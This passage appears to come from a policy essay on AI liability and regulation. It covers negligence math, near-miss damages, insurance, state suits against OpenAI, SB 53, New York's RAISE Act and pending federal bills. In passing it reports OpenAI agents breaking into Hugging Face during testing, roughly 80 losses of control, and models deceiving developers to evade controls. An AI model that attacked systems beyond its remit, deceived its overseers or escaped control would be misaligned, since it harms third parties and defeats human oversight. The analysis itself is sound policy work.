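A hypothetical example shows why the ability to pay matters. Suppose a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of a $500 billion harm from 0.1% to 0.05%. It would reduce expected harm by 0.05% × $500 billion = $250 million, which is more than it costs, so a firm that skipped it would be negligent under the negligence formula.

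Under strict liability, a firm with only $10 billion to lose would save just 0.05% × $10 billion = $5 million in expected damages by taking the precaution, so it has a financial reason to skip it. Negligence law gives a slightly stronger incentive, because a firm that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the harm occurred. The firm would then save 0.1% × $10 billion = $10 million, which is still only a tenth of the precaution's cost. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof, because it could not pay the full damages a court might award.

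Under strict liability, the precaution pays for itself only if the firm has at least $200 billion to lose. Some frontier developers or their parent companies are now worth over $1 trillion, so they could have reason to take the precaution even though a startup would not. Liability now gives too little incentive mainly for smaller firms and for still larger harms. If the harm were $10 trillion, the same precaution would be worth $5 billion to society but at most $500 million to a firm worth $1 trillion. The firm would probably also lose much of its value after causing such a disaster, leaving less for the victims.

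A developer is more likely to escape a lawsuit when the harm affects many people slightly, takes years to appear or is hard to trace. If someone runs an open-weight model on a private computer, the developer has no record of what it did, and investigators may never find one. Victims may also struggle to collect damages from a developer in another country. At worst, a catastrophic harm might leave no functioning court, and Tran argues that such a harm could exceed what any one country's institutions can handle.

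Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation because courts get involved only after someone is hurt, whereas a regulator has to supervise everyone. This advantage matters a lot with millions of drivers, but much less with only a handful of frontier developers. Lawsuits can also be expensive. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that courts in nine states are set to consider many of the same claims against the company.

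Shavell's test therefore favors liability for most of the ordinary injuries AI causes, and regulation for catastrophes. Shavell thought it often made sense to use both.

### Damages for near misses, and compulsory insurance

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argued for strict liability, compulsory insurance and a new use of punitive damages, which courts normally award to punish malicious or reckless conduct. Under his proposal, if an AI system caused a small harm that could easily have been a disaster, a court would make the developer pay for the risk of that disaster as well as the harm.

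In the same example, a 0.1% chance of a $500 billion harm has an expected cost of $500 million. If the model also has a 10% chance of causing a near miss, and courts award $5 billion after a near miss, the developer faces an expected cost of 10% × $5 billion = $500 million, and even the $10 billion firm could pay the award. A $100 million precaution that halved the risk of a near miss would then save the firm an expected $250 million, so the firm would buy it. If the precaution prevented only the catastrophe, the firm would still have little reason to buy it.

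The Hugging Face break-in looks like the kind of case Weil has in mind, but a court would struggle to estimate how likely it was to become a disaster. The Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages more than nine times a victim's compensation will rarely be constitutional. If the compensation were $1 million, a $5 billion award would be 5,000 times as large. Large awards would give developers another reason to hide near misses.

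Compulsory insurance would help with judgment-proof firms, because victims could collect from an insurer. But an insured firm has less reason to be careful, a problem called moral hazard. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) examines when insurers' efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this problem. Insurers can charge risky firms more or refuse to cover them, inspect firms' safety practices, and pay for safety research.

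Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurance does the most good against catastrophes that hurt bystanders. Bystanders, unlike customers, can't put pressure on a company by taking their business elsewhere. He therefore recommends requiring developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, through a single specialist insurer that they would ideally own together. A developer could not meet the requirement by setting up a company to insure only itself. He doesn't expect such a shared insurer to emerge unless governments intervene.

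Other scholars are more skeptical of insurance. Insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information to avoid liability. Insurers would also have no past AI catastrophes on which to base their prices. And a $500 billion policy would be more than three times the roughly $140 billion that natural disasters cost insurers worldwide in 2024, so the insurer itself might be unable to pay.

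Compulsory insurance is also a rule that applies before harm occurs. If a developer needs coverage before it can release a model, an insurer can block the release by refusing to provide it. Sacks's objection to approval processes might apply here too, although a private company would make the decision.

### The suits against OpenAI

In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, also naming Sam Altman, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). Eight more states filed coordinated suits in October, and California sued in November.

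| Filed in 2026 | Plaintiff | Main legal claims | What the plaintiff wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | Product liability, negligence, deceptive practices | Penalties and limits on collecting children's data |
| October 14 | Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska, West Virginia | Consumer protection | Changes to ChatGPT, penalties, damages |
| November 16 | California | Unfair competition, public nuisance | Changes to OpenAI's practices, penalties, restitution, surrender of profits |

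The October suits are mainly about ChatGPT. The states say it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped or failed to discourage people who were considering suicide or violence. They also raise the problem of agents acting on their own, and Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests its agents. Lawsuits can therefore address how a model is developed as well as how it is used.

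The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful. This helps them avoid some of the problems in a negligence suit, because a state can often win a deception case without proving that the company caused a particular injury. But a company that promised less about safety would be harder to sue this way.

California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a judge counted 80 losses of control as one violation each, the total would be only $400,000 (80 × $2,500 × 2). It could be far higher if the judge counted every misleading statement to customers. A court order could matter more than the money, because the state also wants the judge to make OpenAI change how it develops and tests models.

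OpenAI says it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the break-in, and objects that California is singling it out for an industry-wide problem. A lawsuit does bind only the companies it names, but in November four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX together, in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). However, private plaintiffs can sue under that California law only if they have lost money or property themselves, which nonprofits may struggle to show.

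California sued quickly, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. A final result could take years. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that forty-two attorneys general took part in litigation against Meta in 2023. Meta did not settle with the states until August 2026.

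That settlement was worth $18 billion and included new child-safety measures, so slow lawsuits can still have large effects. But products change while lawsuits proceed. All the harms in the October suits may have occurred before OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August, according to the Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The states say it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous.

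Some of the October demands would also restrict development of self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). This would be a stricter pre-harm rule than anything in SB 1047, which let developers judge their own models. A judge would have to decide what counts as proof of alignment, which AI researchers disagree about.

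## Disclosure, audits and government review before release

Newsom's veto left California with what the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) called the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act early may get the rules wrong because they know little about the danger, but if they wait for better evidence, it may come from a disaster. Disclosure rules are a compromise. They apply before any harm occurs, but they mostly require companies to reveal how they handle risk and let them choose their own precautions.

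After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, led the group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, endorsed no bill. It argued that developers know things about their products that outsiders cannot see, and cited the tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking for decades. It recommended published safety practices, legal protection for outside testers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting incidents. It also accepted simulations and adversarial tests, as well as past harm, as evidence for policy, so it supported the wait-and-see side less than Li's role might suggest.

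The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the main frontier AI bills in California, New York and Michigan put more weight on transparency and less on liability than SB 1047 had.

### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

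A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company tests for catastrophic risk, which results would make it add safeguards, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. It must also cover models the company uses only internally. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A model must have contributed to the incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by evading human control, or by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

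A large developer that releases a new frontier model must publish a report that summarizes its risk assessments and describes how much outsiders took part in them. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months by default.

Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of incident count:

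- theft of or tampering with a model's parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or report what the law requires, makes a false statement about risk or breaks its own framework. These fines don't depend on harm, unlike those in the final SB 1047, but $1 million is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days.

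The list of incidents has a bigger gap because it leaves out most near misses, which are the most useful incidents to report if disclosure is supposed to give early warning. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without killing or injuring anyone, so SB 53 probably required a report only if the episode met the narrow test for deception. The same is true of most of the roughly 80 losses of control that OpenAI described to investigators. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a draft federal bill from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have counted incidents without actual harm, although it left out deception.

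The first public dispute over compliance came within weeks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required for models with high cyber capability. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying the framework required those safeguards only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods. When a company writes its own rules and leaves them ambiguous, a regulator has to argue with it over what they mean. California relied mainly on much older laws when it sued OpenAI in November.

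### Why some critics of SB 1047 came round

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, before the legislature passed it. It still preferred federal rules, but argued that powerful AI would be developed before Washington agreed on them. Leading developers already published safety frameworks, and Anthropic argued that a legal duty would stop them from dropping the practice under competitive pressure. The bill was also close to what Anthropic had requested in July 2024, though it left out the shared liability for defective protocols.

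Dean Ball, who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, made a similar shift. He had opposed SB 1047, but in October 2024 he and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who expects AI to become dangerous soon, argued in *TIME* for more transparency from frontier developers. They disagreed about how great the risks were, but both thought the public needed to know what the companies were building and how they tested it. Ball later praised SB 53's drafters for their technical understanding and restraint. A skeptic can accept disclosure without conceding that a catastrophe is likely, because the disclosures might show that it is unlikely.

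Some in the industry opposed even these requirements. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association called California's bill "overly prescriptive and burdensome", according to Route Fifty's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* (2025).

### New York, and who checks the checkers

New York's RAISE Act was originally stricter than SB 53. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amendments brought it close to SB 53 by removing the ban on release and cutting the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a shorter deadline than SB 53 for incident reports, 72 hours,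 and assigned oversight to a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which already examines banks.

Neither law requires developers to hire an auditor. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement. In 2026, California enacted two laws on auditing. SB 813 provides for independent verification organizations, private bodies that the state recognizes as fit to assess AI systems. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register with the state and meet standards of independence.

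The quality of private auditors matters because the main federal bills rely on them too. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, is quoted in Capitol Releases as wanting a competitive market of verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects competition to weaken audits if nobody sets standards for auditors, because companies will choose the cheapest and least bothersome ones. The credit-rating agencies that banks paid to grade their mortgage bonds before 2008 are a reason to take this concern seriously. Registering auditors helps only if the state can remove those who are lenient with clients.

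### Other governments

The European Union's 2021 proposal for an AI Act would have sorted systems into risk tiers by use, banned a few uses, and imposed strict duties on others, such as hiring and credit scoring. After ChatGPT appeared, lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models, which had no single use to classify, and heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk".

China requires a security assessment and registration before a company offers certain generative AI services to the public, although much of the assessment concerns political and other prohibited content. Britain has no such rule, but its AI Security Institute tests frontier models by agreement with the developers.

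| Regime | Trigger | Duty before release | Consequence after harm | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 10^26 operations; main duties also need $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Report serious incidents in 15 days; fines up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Report in 72 hours; fines up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
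| EU (AI Act) | General-purpose models; systemic risk presumed above 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission; test for and reduce systemic risks | Report serious incidents; fines up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, Commission enforcement since August 2026 |
| China | Public generative AI services able to influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | Orders to correct or suspend the service; penalties under other laws | In force since August 2023 |
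| UK | None in law | None binding; voluntary testing | General law only | No frontier AI statute |
| US federal | Unpublished framework | None binding; voluntary review up to 30 days before release | General law only | Voluntary accord; bills pending |

Under the American and European laws, companies can be fined for breaching their duties whether or not anyone was hurt. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the maximum fine is $600 million in Europe and $1 million in California.

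### Washington reverses itself

The first federal rule was also about disclosure. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and share the results of their safety tests. The order gave the government no new power to stop a release. Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished a rule requiring regular reports.

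The Trump administration then tried to limit state AI regulation. The Senate had voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strip a ten-year moratorium on such regulation from a budget bill. In December, Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so overriding state laws with federal law (preemption) still required Congress or the courts.

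Both sides of the dispute also raised political money. Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favored a single, lighter national framework. Super PACs can spend without limit on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. One of Leading the Future's first targets was Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who had sponsored the RAISE Act. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group on the other side.

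*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) traces the White House's change of course to April 2026, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model. The model's hacking abilities alarmed officials who had been dismissing such risks for months. In June, Trump signed an order inviting developers to submit frontier models for review up to 30 days before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, called participation voluntary in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

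In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) still listed the review process, the definition of a frontier model and whether the scheme was really voluntary as open questions. The administration had not published the framework by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. The White House has also exerted control over who gets access to the strongest models, and Conner asks whether the framework stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. If it does, Britain's voluntary testing programme could lose access to the models that most need testing.

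The White House denies that it approves releases. That seems right in a narrow legal sense, since no statute requires a developer to get its consent. But a company may not feel free to refuse the government. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to lift its limits on military uses of Claude. Given that precedent, a developer might wait for informal approval even if nobody has ordered it to. Under a licensing law, it would at least know the criteria and could appeal a refusal.

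In September six companies signed an accord with the White House: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The accord set no dates for its four commitments, but the companies agreed on some dates at a December meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By December 31 each company is to set up an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies also aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

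These pledges go further than SB 53 on auditing, but they are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Amazon and Microsoft, which also develop large models, have not signed.

### What the government could block, and on what proof

Congress has been slower. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The proposals have become much stronger, though. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

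In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which grew out of the draft Great American AI Act. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, says it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development as well as its deployment. Trahan released a revised version in November that adds catastrophic risk from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own more capable successors. Independent organizations would evaluate the models, but the bill sets no binding federal safety standards, so the government would presumably have to justify a suspension by the danger of the particular model rather than by a failed test.

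Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, is a licensing bill. If the evidence is unclear, it would keep an advanced model off the market, whereas FRONTIER would allow the release unless the government acts. Independent organizations would do the evaluations under both bills.

The SAFE AI Act, from Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside the companies. A model would have to meet government standards before its developer could deploy it, even internally, and the secretary could block one that looked unacceptably dangerous. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes a separate emergency power for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended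 actions against third parties, which fits the Hugging Face case.

SAFE also goes furthest in letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of its research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The emergency power would start almost at once, but most of the bill would take effect only after 18 months. Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, estimates about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year on the current path. If he is even roughly right, most of the bill could take effect too late.

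Anthropic's own draft bill, which Politico published in October, would require much more proof. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reports that it covers models above 10^25 operations and has a $500 million revenue test. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

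To stop the model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which could halt it for 45 days. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 1047's sponsors, complained that the draft doesn't tell the judge to weigh the harm of letting the model go ahead (Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*).

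Requiring harm to be "imminent" could stop the government from delaying a model that poses a serious risk. Suppose experts gave a model a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm in the next three years. The expected loss would be $5 billion, probably far more than a 45-day delay would cost, but a judge could reasonably find that the harm was not imminent. There is still a decent argument for a high standard, because an administration that can block a model on thin evidence can also punish a company it dislikes, and Anthropic has more reason than most to worry about that. A lower standard of proof with quick court review would also protect developers, and would make it easier to act on a danger that is serious but not imminent.

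Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned ideas the company had been promoting for months into bill text and left out some it would like to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company's proposals for slowing the pace of development were too new to include. He also promised to revise the wording on preemption. Hashim was very critical of the draft but thought it was better than the July version of FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated research.

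The Hugging Face attack is a useful test of all four. Under Anthropic's draft, nobody could have blocked the models involved without showing a threat on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. MONITOR's license would have come too late because OpenAI had not yet tried to release the models. The government could have used FRONTIER's power over development, but only if it had known there was a problem. SAFE has the best chance because its evaluators would already have been inside the company, but the models attacked during testing, which is what the evaluators would have been there to do.

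### Whether federal law should be a floor or a ceiling

The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft's wording could override all three state laws on frontier developers, including Illinois's SB 315. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but worse than nothing because it would displace so much state law.

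*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a similar exchange in September. Their bill would override state laws, but it would also impose a duty of care on developers and let the federal government block models. Anthropic's draft would override state laws too, and would stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set safety standards, so only another act of Congress could have made the rules stricter.

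By December none of the three main bills preempted stronger state laws. Only SAFE had sponsors from both parties, because Obernolte had not formally joined the new FRONTIER Act.

California may move first again. On November 18 it published a report, commissioned by Newsom, that called for independent monitors in the labs, emergency shutdown orders when a catastrophe is imminent, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement. According to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to start working with the legislature on the recommendations in January. The shutdown orders would let the state act before anyone was hurt, as SB 1047's injunctions would have.
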